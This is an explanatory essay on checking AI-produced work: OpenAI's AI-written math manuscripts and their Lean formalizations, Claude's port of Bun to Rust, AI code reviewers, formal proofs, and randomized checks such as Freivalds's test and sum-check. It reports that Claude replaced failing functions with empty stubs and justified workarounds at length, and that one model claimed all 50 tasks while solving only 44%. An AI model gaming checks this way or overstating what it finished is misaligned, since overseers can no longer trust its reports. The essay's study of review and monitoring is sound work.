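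In about 38 of the 290 cases, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, and sometimes it proves an intermediate result instead. One paper claims an unrestricted proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in commutative algebra open since 1960. The headline theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. Buzzard considers that result impressive, but it is not the conjecture. He has the impression that OpenAI released what it had while some formalizations were unfinished. If his numbers are right, about 250 manuscripts, or 35%, came with code that at least states the main theorem. For the other 470 or so, readers have to trust the text.

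OpenAI mentioned protocols for revising papers, so it evidently expected some of them to need correction. But its announcement contained no explicit warning about errors and no estimate of how many results might be wrong.

### One wrong sign

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces the withdrawals to a single sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript, and the other two depended on the construction in that argument. One of the three dealt with a special case of the Hodge conjecture. None of them had Lean code, so Lean's kernel, which would have rejected the faulty step, never checked them.

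When papers depend on each other in this way, limited checking time is best spent on the papers that others rely on. Suppose that two papers rely on a third, and that each has a 2% chance of containing a fatal error of its own. Among a thousand such trios, about 99 papers would lack a valid proof. Now suppose that someone checks one paper in each trio, catches any error in it, and withdraws whatever depends on it. Checking the paper that the others rely on leaves about 39 bad papers in circulation, compared with about 79 after checking one of the dependent papers, so it removes three times as many. OpenAI's collection has almost two manuscripts for every problem, so other groups of papers probably share foundations too.

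Dependence also makes the number of withdrawals hard to interpret. Three withdrawals out of 722 is about 0.4%, but all three reflect one mistake, and the count covers only what somebody happened to find within a day. DeMillo and Lipton write that OpenAI also revised some manuscripts because of errors, and that the collection reportedly contains multiple defects, but they don't identify any. Buzzard wrote on Xena on 12 November that nobody had yet systematically run the basic tests on the papers that had Lean code, though he had no reason to think any would fail.

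The collection has no reliable error rate, but experts could estimate one by reading a random sample. If they read 60 of the roughly 430 manuscripts without Lean code and found no errors, an error rate above 5% would be unlikely. At two weeks per manuscript, this would take one person a little over two years, or a dozen people about ten weeks. The estimate would cover only errors that careful readers notice, and the Kepler referees' experience suggests that they would miss some.

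### Label or withhold

A company with several hundred unread proofs can publish them and state how far each has been checked, or withhold them until someone has checked them. A week before the release, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, an independent group at the Institute for Advanced Study, mostly favored publishing. The group had asked mathematicians what responsible release would mean after OpenAI announced, without giving details, that it had many results. It received more than 600 replies.

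AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) bases its recommendations on whether a person understands the paper. If a mathematician fully understands it and takes responsibility for it, the usual customs of a preprint, peer review and talks apply. If nobody understands it yet, the company that produced it should still release it as soon as possible, but with more documentation. The company should also formalize the proof as far as it can. If that would cause unacceptable delay, it should state clearly how much of the proof has a formal version. OpenAI consulted AGMAI and said that it had drawn on the recommendations, though it followed some more closely than others.

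| Recommendation | October release |
|---|---|
| Formalize where possible and state the status of the rest | Lean code for 40–45% of papers by Buzzard's figures, some of it covering only lesser results |
| Use a scholarly repository that no AI company controls | OpenAI's own GitHub repository, with community-hosted alternatives still under consideration |
| For each result, give the model's name, the prompts, a summary of its reasoning, the time and the cost | An unnamed internal model, ten reasoning summaries for the whole collection, and estimates of computing used |
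| Report how many comparable problems the model failed to solve | Statistics on the number of problems attempted |
| Fund work on human understanding, with existing nonprofits deciding where the money goes | A promise to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes |
| Stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models | A statement that such testing should continue |

The request about failed problems matters because the number of failures affects how far a reader should trust the successes. Suppose the model really solved 335 of its 4,000 problems, and OpenAI's screening let through 1% of the 3,665 failures. The company would then release 372 solutions, of which about 37, or one in ten, would be wrong. If the model had solved 335 of only 400 problems, the same screening would let through fewer than one wrong solution. These error rates are invented, but 4,000 is roughly the number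 of problems OpenAI's model attempted. A reader who saw only the released solutions could not tell the two situations apart.

A label is useful only if it is specific, and "comes with Lean code" is not. The Kepler project offers a better model. Because the proof was so large, Hales and colleagues did not get all of it through one session of their proof assistant. They formalized this statement instead:

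(the nonlinear inequalities hold) and (the list of graphs is complete) ⇒ the Kepler conjecture.

They proved the two assumptions separately, and had finished the one about the graphs years earlier. Anyone who saw only that line would have known exactly what else needed checking. The two papers that failed because of the sign error could have included a statement of the same form, with the disputed construction as an assumption. The withdrawal would then have left a correct but much less interesting theorem, and readers would have known from the start which part might be wrong. AGMAI similarly suggests that a company might describe a paper as formalized "modulo standard results", meaning that the check assumes certain accepted theorems.

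The case for withholding a proof until it is fully checked depends on how long the check takes. Withholding the Kepler proof in 1998 would have kept it out of print for sixteen years, which would have been absurd for a result that most experts believed. By September 2026 an AI system could formalize Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. A company with tools like that has much less excuse for releasing a proof first and formalizing it later. If OpenAI had published only papers whose Lean code stated the main theorem, it would have released about 250 manuscripts and avoided all three withdrawals. It would also have held back several hundred others, most of them perhaps correct. Some would have been delayed for a long time, because Lean's library still lacks basic definitions in parts of mathematics.

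A precise label seems the better policy for mathematics, mainly because publication is fairly easy to reverse. OpenAI withdrew its three papers in a day, before much could have been built on them. But a withdrawal only helps readers who learn of it, so the group also asks for permanent identifiers and a record of every change. Labels don't prevent another harm. DeMillo and Lipton cite the mathematician Terence Tao's warning that undigested machine solutions contaminate the field by discouraging people from looking for more illuminating routes. A wrong solution does more damage, since people may abandon a problem that is still open.

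Two weeks after the withdrawals, thirty-two mathematicians from universities, government and industry met at Harvard for two days to discuss research in the age of AI. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends formal proof as a supplement to existing practice. Unless a paper's authors have divided the work into clear roles, they should together understand it "at a granular level" and answer for its claims, even if it has been checked formally or by AI. OpenAI's manuscripts, which list the company as author, would have trouble meeting that standard. But the report also supports separate repositories for AI-generated results, and it recommends that universities give credit to people who turn a verified AI proof into readable mathematics. These recommendations are reasonably compatible with the authorship standard, since an unread proof can go into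 a repository and become an ordinary paper once somebody understands it.

### Proof as a social process

In 1979 the computer scientists Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis attacked the movement to prove computer programs correct in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*. They argued that mathematicians believe a theorem after others have read the proof, criticized it, simplified it, generalized it and used it in their own work, not because somebody has derived it from axioms. A formal verification of a program, they said, is so long, mechanical and unreadable that nobody puts it through that process, so it can't gain the reliability that the process provides.

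*Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (August 2026) connects this to a related argument that the philosopher James Fetzer made in 1988. Fetzer argued that a formal proof relates formal objects to each other, so it cannot establish that a formal object matches something outside the formal system, such as the behaviour of a physical machine. The paper applies his point to mathematics. Suppose somebody wants a computer to check that a formal statement S correctly expresses an informal question Q. The computer can compare S only with another formal statement, S′, so somebody first has to translate Q into S′, and the same doubt then arises about S′. However many translations there are, a person eventually has to judge whether a formal statement means what mathematicians intended.

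DeMillo and Lipton updated the 1979 argument in November 2026, in response to OpenAI's release. Their best example concerns definitions. By Euler's formula, V − E + F = 2 for a solid with flat faces, where V, E and F are the numbers of corners, edges and faces. Euler had in mind solids in one piece without holes, but he lacked the concepts to say so, because they did not exist yet. A solid shaped like a picture frame gives 0, and a cube with a cubical cavity inside gives 4. Mathematicians needed about a century of counterexamples and argument to work out which solids the formula is about. If a proof checker had accepted Euler's theorem under too narrow a definition, that result would have given nobody a reason to start the argument.

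Other parts of their case are weaker. They say that a reader of a Lean-verified proof has to trust the AI model's own reasoning, among other things, but Lean's kernel checks only the finished proof, wherever it came from. They also predict that formal provers "will always report *FAILED*" on truly interesting theorems, because mathematicians never stop refining the definitions. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture contradicts this.

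The Kepler conjecture is an awkward case for this thesis. Conditions favored the social process, since the problem was famous and twelve expert referees patiently spent years on the proof. The referees became strongly convinced but got no further, because people are bad at checking proofs of that kind. The formal proof settled the matter. Hales and colleagues consider formal proofs more reliable "by orders of magnitude" than proofs that have only been peer reviewed, and the hundreds of errors they corrected support this view.

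But the project was also intensely social. Groups in Munich, Pittsburgh and Hanoi worked on it together, and Hales writes that every week he asked whether it would help more to formalize the existing argument or to improve the mathematics. Until near the end, improving the mathematics was always the better choice. This produced a shorter proof and a book explaining it. An AI system that formalizes an argument in days may establish the theorem just as firmly without helping anyone understand why it holds.

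This suggests a simple reply to DeMillo and Lipton, that a machine check establishes truth but doesn't provide understanding. Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician at the Université du Québec à Montréal, more or less accepts this in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). He believes results that Lean has verified but regards this as an appeal to authority. In his account, mathematicians learn by trying to refute a claim. Someone who tries to picture a straight line crossing a circle at three points soon becomes convinced that it can cross at two at most, and also sees why. Lean rejects every unjustified step, as a sceptic would, but someone who reads its verdict has not tried to refute the claim themselves.

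DeMillo and Lipton would say that this concedes too much, because they think a proof that nobody can read is useless even if it is correct. They write that it transmits only a single bit, verified or not verified. But that bit can be valuable. Thousands of published theorems assume the Riemann hypothesis, and if a proof of it were verified, mathematicians could use those theorems without the assumption. DeMillo and Lipton answer that nobody goes through the literature deleting "if" clauses, and that the interesting ideas in a conditional theorem were interesting already. That may be true for people who study the theorems for their ideas, but it is less persuasive for anyone who needs to apply the conclusions. Hales thinks the value of mathematics lies precisely in its reliability as a support for science.

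DeMillo and Lipton also challenged AI companies to choose one theorem, submit an abstract to a meeting of the American Mathematical Society, which accepts all reasonable ones, and send somebody who can explain the proof and answer questions from the audience. This is a good test of whether anyone understands a result. Although Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis was correct, he would probably have failed the test on the day of the release because he had not yet mastered the proof.

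## Rewriting a large program with AI and tests

People use programs they know contain bugs, so a check too weak for a proof, which mathematicians want to be right in every detail, can be good enough for software. Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs outside a web browser, gets more than 22 million downloads a month. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, had Claude translate it from the programming language Zig to Rust. Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that the Zig version had 535,496 lines, excluding comments, and that the port took 11 days. The AI work cost about $165,000 at list prices. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, so it had a commercial interest in the port's success.

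Sumner wanted Rust because its compiler rejects code that could use memory after releasing it, or release it twice. In Zig, the programmer decides when to release each piece of memory, and Bun kept crashing because of these two mistakes. Sumner estimates that the port would have taken three engineers about a year by hand, with no time to fix anything else, so nobody would have attempted it.

### Checking the port

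Sumner first spent about three hours working out with Claude how each Zig pattern should look in Rust. Claude wrote this into a guide and tried the procedure on three files. Then about 64 copies of Claude at a time worked through all 1,448 files. One copy translated a file, two others looked for mistakes, and a fourth applied the corrections. At their fastest, they produced 1,300 lines a minute, but none of the code worked yet.

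The compiler then reported about 16,000 errors. When Sumner asked for code that compiled, Claude replaced some of the failing functions with empty stubs, which compiled but did nothing. Claude also wrote long comments justifying its workarounds. Sumner told the copies of Claude reviewing the code to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification. The problem stopped within hours.

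Stubs would have had trouble passing the tests anyway. A test runs part of a program and compares the results with the expected ones, and each comparison is called an assertion. Bun's tests are written in TypeScript, which Bun runs, so they worked on the new version without translation. On Linux there were 60,624 tests with almost 1.4 million assertions. At first 972 test files failed, and two days later 23 did. On 14 May every test passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor. Sumner confirmed that the tests had really run, tried some commands by hand, and made the Rust code the main version.

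The tests verify the program only partially, since any program that gives the right results on the tested inputs will pass. The compiler's guarantee covers every input, but only for memory errors and a few related kinds. It also has gaps, because Rust lets programmers mark a block of code "unsafe" and take responsibility for its safety themselves. About 4% of Bun's Rust code is in such blocks, many of which call C or C++ libraries, which Rust's compiler does not check.

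One mistake the AI reviewers caught was in such a gap. The new code called a C library to close a connection, then immediately freed the connection's memory, which the library still needed. The code compiled, but it would have caused the kind of crash Sumner was trying to eliminate.

### Nineteen regressions

By 8 July Sumner knew of 19 regressions, things that worked in the old version but broke in the new one, and his team had fixed them all. He blames most of them on code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently.

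For example, Zig's `assert` always runs the code inside it, while Rust's `debug_assert!` drops that code from release builds, the versions users get. One assertion contained code that updated a list Bun needed for refreshing web pages during development, so refreshing sometimes failed in release builds but not in debug builds. Another regression crashed Bun on certain text with an odd number of bytes, where the old version had ignored the last byte. A third put a stray "r" after package names in a menu.

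In the most instructive one, Claude had written 64 where the original had 2,048, with a comment that a later phase would supply the real value, but none did. This cut the number of long file names that Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000. Some real projects exceeded the new limit, but no test used that many files. A person reading the line would have had a good chance of noticing the comment.

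The AI reviewers' job was to confirm that the Rust code matched the Zig code, so they were most likely to pass lines that looked alike in the two languages. By Sumner's count, the new version fixes 128 bugs from the last Zig version, compared with the 19 regressions it introduced. That is a good trade, although the 19 includes only regressions noticed within eight weeks.

During those weeks the Rust version was available as a preview, and from 17 June it also ran inside Anthropic's Claude Code. Willison (2026), in *Claude Code uses Bun written in Rust now*, confirmed this by finding the names of 563 Rust files in his own copy. Sumner says barely anyone noticed the change, which is reassuring about common uses but much less so about rare ones. The first stable release came on 20 August. Sumner (2026), in *Bun v1.4.3*, announced fixes for another 166 issues in October, but that total is a poor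 measure of the port because any busy project also fixes years-old bugs.

### Reading half a million lines

A careful reviewer might read 300 lines of code an hour. At that rate, reviewing 535,000 lines would take one person about 1,800 hours, or roughly a year of full-time work, and reviewing a single minute of Claude's fastest output would take more than four hours.

Sumner writes that he read a lot of the code himself, comparing the old and new versions side by side, and checked whether the AI reviewers were catching discrepancies. Even reading for twelve hours a day, he would have got through about 40,000 lines in 11 days, or 7% of the total. So most of the new code probably went into Bun without any person reading it.

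Paying people to read it for 1,800 hours at $100 an hour would have cost $180,000, not much more than the AI work. Ten reviewers could have finished in about five weeks. But only a few people knew Bun well enough to do this properly, and they would have had to stop other work. Their reading would also have been far from a guarantee that the code was correct, as the Kepler referees' experience with a much shorter text shows.

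GitHub left more room for human review when it rebuilt the software that runs its Copilot coding agent. The port from TypeScript to more than 800,000 lines of Rust took about 14.5 weeks. Toub (2026), who drove the port, writes in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* that GitHub could not have afforded a rewrite of this size before AI agents. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) puts the AI cost at about $120,000 and Toub's own time at three weeks.

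Sumner had replaced everything at once because he thought a gradual port would fill Bun with temporary code. Toub's team replaced one component at a time and kept releasing new versions, 135 in all. If something broke after a release, the team could look for the cause in a small recent change and go back to the previous version. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that there were 128 changes and that people reviewed them alongside automated tests. The changes averaged more than 6,000 lines each, which would take about 21 hours to read at 300 lines an hour. According to Jovanović's *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (2026), no human read all of this new code either.

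### The old program as a specification

Both projects had an advantage that most software lacks. Nobody has written down everything that Bun should do, but the old version does it, so anyone with a question can run the old version and see. Engineer's Codex makes this point about rewrites in general. If old(x) is what the old program produces from an input x, the requirement for the new one is

new(x) = old(x) for every x.

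The requirement that the new program behave the same way as the old one is a complete specification. It also makes tests easy to create, because nobody has to work out the right answers by hand. A computer can keep generating inputs, run both programs on each one and report any difference.

The browser project Ladybird used this method when it ported part of its JavaScript engine from C++ to Rust with AI help. The developer required the old and new code to produce identical output, byte for byte, according to the announcement quoted in Willison (2026). The port of about 25,000 lines took two weeks and caused no regressions. This part of an engine is ideal for the method because it only turns text into instructions. Bun also opens network connections and starts other programs, and its output depends on timing and the machine, so two correct runs may differ.

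One way to measure how good a set of tests is is to plant deliberate mistakes in the program and count how many the tests catch. *Rewriting Scientific Software with Agents* (Turner, 2026) describes an add-on for Claude Code that does this after comparing the old and new programs on the same inputs. If the tests catch 90 out of 100 planted mistakes, then 90% is a rough estimate of the detection rate *c* in the first section's formula. The estimate applies only to planted mistakes. If someone had planted mistakes in Bun, few would have resembled a limit that only matters with 270,000 file names.

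An old program is also an imperfect specification. Engineer's Codex warns that agents tend to miss behaviour that nobody wrote down. A faithful port also copies the program's bugs. Claude carried over an off-by-one error from the Zig code, and the lower limit on file names then made it possible to trigger. Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, had a low opinion of the original, and recalls in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026) that Sumner's early way of working led to "mediocre outcomes in terms of engineering". Kelley had just lost one of Zig's best-known projects, but the long list of memory bugs that Sumner gives as his reason for leaving partly supports Kelley's view.

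The old program may also keep changing. In November several people released AI-written Rust versions of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, replied that the original had gained about 200 bug fixes in the roughly three weeks since, and that the copies had none of them (quoted in Willison, 2026).

A new program has no earlier version to compare it with. OpenAI's *Harness engineering* describes a program that grew from an empty repository to about a million lines in five months. Three engineers directed the company's Codex agent, which wrote the code, and they merged about 1,500 changes, or 3.5 per engineer per day. If each change added an average of 670 lines, an engineer reading 300 lines an hour would need almost eight hours to read 3.5 changes.

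Tests for a new program have to be based on somebody's idea of what it should do. If an AI agent misunderstands the request and writes both the program and the tests, both will contain the same mistake and every test will pass. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, warns that passing tests may not exercise the behaviour that matters. Jarmak also reports an evaluation in which one model submitted work for all 50 tasks, but an outside check found that it had solved only 44% of them.

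### AI reviewers and the mistakes they share

OpenAI began training AI models to criticise code when people were still the main reviewers. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), contractors planted bugs in code so that the researchers knew what a good reviewer should find. The contractors rated written critiques from 1 to 7 on whether they caught the planted bug, missed other serious problems or complained about bugs that did not exist. On mistakes that an AI model had made by itself, the raters preferred the AI critic's comments to human ones 63% of the time. One weakness of the ratings was that a critic could do better on finding bugs by writing more and listing every possible fault.

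That habit makes a reviewer useless at work, because people stop reading the comments. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe the reviewer that OpenAI later put into everyday use. They want each comment to have a positive expected value, which they write as

P(correct) × (cost saved) − (cost of checking the comment) − P(incorrect) × (cost of a false alarm).

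Suppose a real bug takes two hours to fix later, reading a comment takes ten minutes, and a false alarm wastes another ten. A comment is then worth making if it has at least a 15% chance of being right. The reviewer should leave out comments that fall below that threshold, so a review without comments may still have turned up possible bugs. OpenAI accepted that its reviewer would find somewhat fewer bugs so that programmers would trust the ones it reported.

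By October 2025 the system was reviewing more than 100,000 outside changes a day, as well as every change inside OpenAI. It commented on 36% of the changes written entirely by Codex, and programmers changed the code after 46% of those comments. They did so after 53% of its comments on changes written by people. If each flagged change had one comment, about one in six of Codex's changes got a correction it would otherwise have missed.

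Review comments are not easy to judge either. In a talk of the same title, Trębacz (2025) said that she had several times dismissed comments on her own code, and learned only after an hour of investigation that the reviewer was right. She had also begun to see people treat a clean review as proof that code was safe to use.

OpenAI uses the same model to write and review its code. Sumner also used copies of the translating model as reviewers. He ran them in separate conversations, without the translator's reasoning or any earlier work of their own that could bias their reviews. This probably helps with bias, but it can't make up for knowledge the model lacks.

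Adding AI reviewers helps much less if they tend to miss the same bugs. Suppose a program has 1,000 bugs and one reviewer catches 800 of them. If further reviewers are equally good and their misses are independent, a second leaves 40 bugs and a third leaves 8. Now suppose the reviewers are copies of a model that never recognises 150 of the bugs but catches 800 of the other 850. The first copy still catches 800, but the second can help only with the 50 that the first missed by chance. It catches all but about three of those, which leaves about 153 bugs, and no number of further copies will get the total below 150.

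| Check | Bugs left if misses are independent | Bugs left if 150 are invisible to the model |
|---|---|---|
| One AI reviewer | 200 | 200 |
| Two | 40 | 153 |
| Three | 8 | 150 |
| One AI reviewer, plus tests that catch a third of all kinds of bug | 133 | 133 |

As the last row shows, a rather poor set of tests helps more than any number of extra copies of the reviewer, provided the tests don't share the reviewer's blind spots. Bun's port had both tests and extra reviewers, and the tests existed before Claude translated any code.

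Nobody knows how large the invisible share is for real models. Trębacz and colleagues looked for signs of it by comparing how many known bugs their AI reviewer found in code written by people and by Codex. It found more in the human code, and its results on Codex's code fell faster when it had less time to think. Shared blind spots between the reviewer and Codex would explain this, but AI-written bugs may also just be harder to find. The test could not have settled the question because the known bugs were ones an earlier AI reviewer had flagged and people had confirmed, which excluded any bug that both generations of the model miss.

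### Proving that a program is correct

A formal proof can cover all of a program's inputs at once, and people were proving programs correct long before AI could help. The seL4 microkernel, the core of an operating system, controls which programs may use which parts of the computer. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues completed a computer-checked proof that its 8,700 lines of C always behave as a formal specification allows. The proof ran to about 200,000 lines and took about 20 person-years, compared with about two for designing and writing the kernel. It uncovered 160 bugs in the C code, of which testing, early use and other tools had found only 16. The proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware and some 600 lines of assembly code were correct.

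CompCert, a C compiler by Xavier Leroy and colleagues, addresses the need to trust the compiler. It comes with a proof that the compiled code does only what the original program allows. The compiler and proof took about six years of work. In 2011, researchers at the University of Utah tested CompCert and other C compilers with randomly generated programs. They found hundreds of bugs in the other compilers. After six years of processor time, they had found none in the proved part of CompCert, though they did find some in the unproved parts.

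At seL4's rate of about 435 lines of code per year of work, proving Bun correct would take more than 1,200 years. AI is changing this quickly. In September 2025 Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues published a benchmark in which AI models receive a formal specification and have to write both a program and its proof. The models succeeded on 82% of tasks in Dafny, a language whose tools fill in many proof steps automatically, 44% in a version of Rust and 27% in Lean. Most of the programs were small. Early in 2026 Kim Morrison, who works on Lean, had Claude write a Lean version of zlib, a standard library for compressing data. This version, lean-zip, came with a proof that

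decompress(compress(x)) = x for every x.

The theorem proves a property that users of a compression library want, but it doesn't require the library to make files smaller. A "compressor" that returned every file unchanged would satisfy it. Morrison's version also passed the old library's tests, which cover much of what the theorem does not.

Kiran Gopinathan, a researcher who works on program verification, then tested lean-zip with a fuzzer, a program that tries huge numbers of odd inputs to find crashes. More than 100 million runs found no memory errors in the proved code. But the fuzzer crashed the part that reads archive files, which nobody had proved anything about, and exposed a memory error in Lean's runtime. The archive reader and the runtime are both part of the trusted base for anyone who runs lean-zip.

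For Bun, writing a formal specification might soon be harder than writing the proof. A full specification would have to describe JavaScript, several network protocols and three operating systems, and people would have to read it to know what the proof meant. The one-line specification new(x) = old(x) avoids most of this, but it is false for Bun because the new version fixes 128 bugs. Someone would have to list the intended differences, which nobody has done, though it is a much smaller job than specifying all of Bun.

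### Can checking keep up?

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that checking will become the main limit on what people gain from AI. In their model, the cost of automating a task keeps falling as computing gets cheaper, but the cost of verifying the result stays high because it depends on human time, so the gap between them widens. Tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify fall in what they call the "runaway risk zone". Companies profit from using unchecked output for these tasks while others bear much of the risk, so competition pushes companies to use it. They also argue that having AI check AI creates false confidence, because blind spots spread from the producer to the checker.

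Figures from Meta support the first part. According to *RADAR at Meta* (2026), code per developer there rose 105.9% in a year, mostly because of AI agents, and the share of changes that got a timely review fell. If reviewers started by reading all the code and their capacity stayed the same, they could read 49% of it after one such year and 24% after two.

Bun's figures look similar. Lockwood (2026), in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, counted 1,277 open changes from the project's AI account on 9 July and 2,475 on 27 July. The number grew by about 67 a day. At half an hour per change, four people would have to work full time to stop it growing. *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, an account by Piirainen, an unhappy user, puts the total at over 5,000 in August. Claude had translated Bun in 11 days, but the stable release followed 98 days later, after Sumner had promised and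 missed several dates. Not all of those 98 days went to checking, because the release also included many new features, and Bun (2026) reports more than 2,900 fixed issues and 1,517 newly passing tests from Node.js, the older tool that Bun aims to replace.

Checking can be automated too. Meta now lets a system approve some changes without a human reviewer. It has examined more than 535,000 changes and approved over 331,000, which caused production incidents at a fiftieth of the rate of changes that people reviewed. The comparison favors the system because the dangerous changes are left to people. According to the explainer *RADAR*, a change must pass fixed rules, a risk score and an AI review before it is approved. The system may be no better than a human reviewer at judging any particular change, but it gives reviewers more time for the changes that need them.

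Bun's own checks are better evidence for the reply. Since the port, a fuzzer has run Bun's parsers, the parts that read code and data files, 100 billion times, which led to only about 15 corrections for people to review. The checking grew enormously while adding hardly any human work. Catalini and colleagues' warning about shared blind spots does not apply to a fuzzer, a compiler or a test that compares two outputs, because none of these relies on an AI model's judgement. Their argument seems right about work that only a reader can assess, but it is too pessimistic about work with a precise specification, where more computing allows more checking.

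The fuzzer can flag a crash as a failure without human judgment, but people still have to decide whether a new feature is a good idea, or what Bun should do when its old behaviour was a mistake. Catalini and colleagues expect fewer people to be able to make such decisions, because AI is taking over the routine work that teaches them how. After spending a year writing the first version by hand, Sumner could explain to Claude how Bun's Zig code should look in Rust and recognise a bad workaround.

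## Checking a long computation with a few random questions

Bun's tests and reviewers covered part of the program, but nobody could quantify the chance that a mistake remained in the rest. For some computations, a partial check does let us quantify that chance, even if the producer is trying to hide an error. These checks rely on random choice, though random choice alone is not enough.

Suppose an AI system carries out a calculation of 10,000 steps and gets one of them wrong, which makes the final answer wrong. A checker who redoes 100 steps picked at random has a 1% chance of finding the mistake. For a 95% chance, the checker would have to redo 9,500 steps, which saves almost no work. Sampling works badly here because the error is in only one step. A better method is to check something that a single error is likely to change, wherever it occurs.

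### Freivalds's test

The Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a check of this kind in 1977. It tests whether somebody has correctly multiplied two matrices (tables of numbers), A and B. Each entry of the product AB combines a row of A with a column of B. If the matrices are 1,000 by 1,000, the schoolbook method takes 1,000 multiplications for each of the product's million entries, or a billion in total.

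Suppose the producer claims that AB = C, where A, B and C are 1,000-by-1,000 matrices. The checker makes a column r of 1,000 zeros and ones, tossing a coin for each entry. The checker then computes Br, uses it to compute A(Br), and compares the result with Cr. Since A(Br) = (AB)r, C is wrong if the two columns differ. Multiplying a matrix by a column takes a million multiplications, so one round takes three million, and the checker never computes AB.

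Here is a small case in which the producer has got the bottom right entry wrong:

```
A = | 1  2 |   B = | 2  0 |   AB = |  4   6 |   C = |  4   6 |
    | 3  4 |       | 1  3 |        | 10  12 |       | 10  13 |
```

| r | A(Br) | Cr | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | error missed |
| (1, 0) | (4, 10) | (4, 10) | error missed |
| (0, 1) | (6, 12) | (6, 13) | error found |
| (1, 1) | (10, 22) | (10, 23) | error found |

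Two of the four possible columns expose the error, and for a wrong product of any size, at least half of the possible columns do. To see why, let D = AB − C. If C is wrong, D has a nonzero entry d in some row j and column k. Suppose the checker has tossed every coin except the one for position k of r. Row j of Dr will be some number s if that last coin gives 0, and s + d if it gives 1. These cannot both be zero, so at least one of the two results exposes the error. A round therefore misses a wrong product with probability at most 1/2.

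Twenty rounds, each with a new random column, miss an error in C less than once in a million times. They take 60 million multiplications, compared with a billion to recompute all of C. Recomputing 60,000 randomly chosen entries of C would also take 60 million multiplications, but it would find a single wrong entry only 6% of the time.

Unlike a detection rate measured on past or planted errors, Freivalds's limit holds for every wrong C, whatever mistakes the producer tends to make.

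### Sum-check

Polynomials extend the idea to other computations. Two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points. The explainer *SUMCHECK Quickie* (2023) concludes that over a large enough range of numbers, two polynomials of low degree are either identical or different almost everywhere. Suppose two people have copies of a file of a million characters that differ in one character. Comparing a few random positions will almost certainly miss the difference. But if both people treat the characters as coefficients of a polynomial and evaluate it at the same random point, modulo a prime of about 10¹⁸, their results will match less than once in a trillion times.

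In an *interactive proof*, a checker with little computing power questions a producer whose computing power may be unlimited, and the questions are partly random. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the idea in the 1980s. The sum-check protocol, from 1990, is the standard tool for building such proofs. It lets a producer prove the value of a very long sum without the checker adding it up.

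Take the polynomial g(x, y) = 2x + y + 5xy, with all arithmetic modulo 101. The producer claims that its four values with x and y equal to 0 or 1 add up to 11, which is true (0 + 1 + 2 + 8). The conversation then goes like this:

1. The producer adds up over y only and sends the result, g(x, 0) + g(x, 1) = 9x + 1. The checker puts in 0 and 1, gets 1 + 10 = 11 as claimed, and picks a random value for x, say 7. At 7 the line gives 64.
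2. The producer now has to show that g(7, 0) + g(7, 1) = 64, and sends g(7, y) = 36y + 14. The checker gets 14 + 50 = 64 and picks a random y, say 2. At 2 the line gives 86.
3. The checker works out g(7, 2) directly, gets 86, and accepts.

Now suppose the producer claims 12. The true line 9x + 1 would fail the first check, so the producer has to send a false one, such as 10x + 1, which gives 1 + 11 = 12. At x = 7 the false line gives 71 instead of 64, so the producer has to defend another false claim. It might send 43y + 14, which gives 14 + 57 = 71. At y = 2 that line gives 100, but g(7, 2) is 86, so the checker rejects the claim. Two different lines meet at no more than one point, so the producer escapes detection only if a random choice lands on the point where the false line meets the true one. The chance of this over the two rounds is about 2%, and a larger prime makes it negligible.

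The checker could more easily add four terms directly. But with 30 variables, the sum has more than a billion terms, and the checker needs only 30 rounds and one evaluation of g.

These checks fail if the producer can predict the questions. If it knew the checker would pick x = 7, it could send the line 40x + 87. Modulo 101, the line's values at 0 and 1 add up to 12, and its value at 7 is 64, the true value. The producer could answer honestly after that, and the checker would accept a false sum. Freivalds's test has the same weakness, since a producer who knew that r would be (1, 0) could put any numbers in the second column of C. The producer therefore has to commit to each answer before it learns the next question.

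To apply sum-check to a general computation, the producer turns each step into an equation. If a step multiplies a by b and records c, then ab − c is zero when the step is right. A polynomial can encode the whole record of steps, and the checker uses random weights to combine the equations into one sum that should be zero. Adi Shamir proved that every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory has an interactive proof. Such a proof can show that no clash-free timetable exists, a claim for which nobody knows a short certificate. However, the producer might need longer than the age of the universe to compute its answers. Later researchers, beginning with Goldwasser, Yael Tauman Kalai and Guy Rothblum in 2008, found protocols for many ordinary computations that keep the producer's work manageable as well as the checker's.

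### Proofs that nobody reads in full

A *probabilistically checkable proof* replaces the conversation with a long certificate, which the checker reads at a few random places. The producer writes the certificate in an error-correcting code, which turns a message into a longer string so that any two valid strings differ in many positions. A producer who changes one step must then change much of the certificate or leave inconsistencies throughout it. In the early 1990s Sanjeev Arora and others proved that every true NP statement has such a certificate. The checker reads a fixed number of bits, however long the certificate is, and catches a false statement at least half the time.

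The producer has to fix the whole certificate before the checker chooses which parts to read. In practice, producers usually send a short cryptographic fingerprint of the certificate first, which is how blockchains use these proofs. In principle, someone could produce such a certificate for a proof checker's run on the 61.6-gigabyte export of the Riemann proof, and people could then verify the run on a phone.

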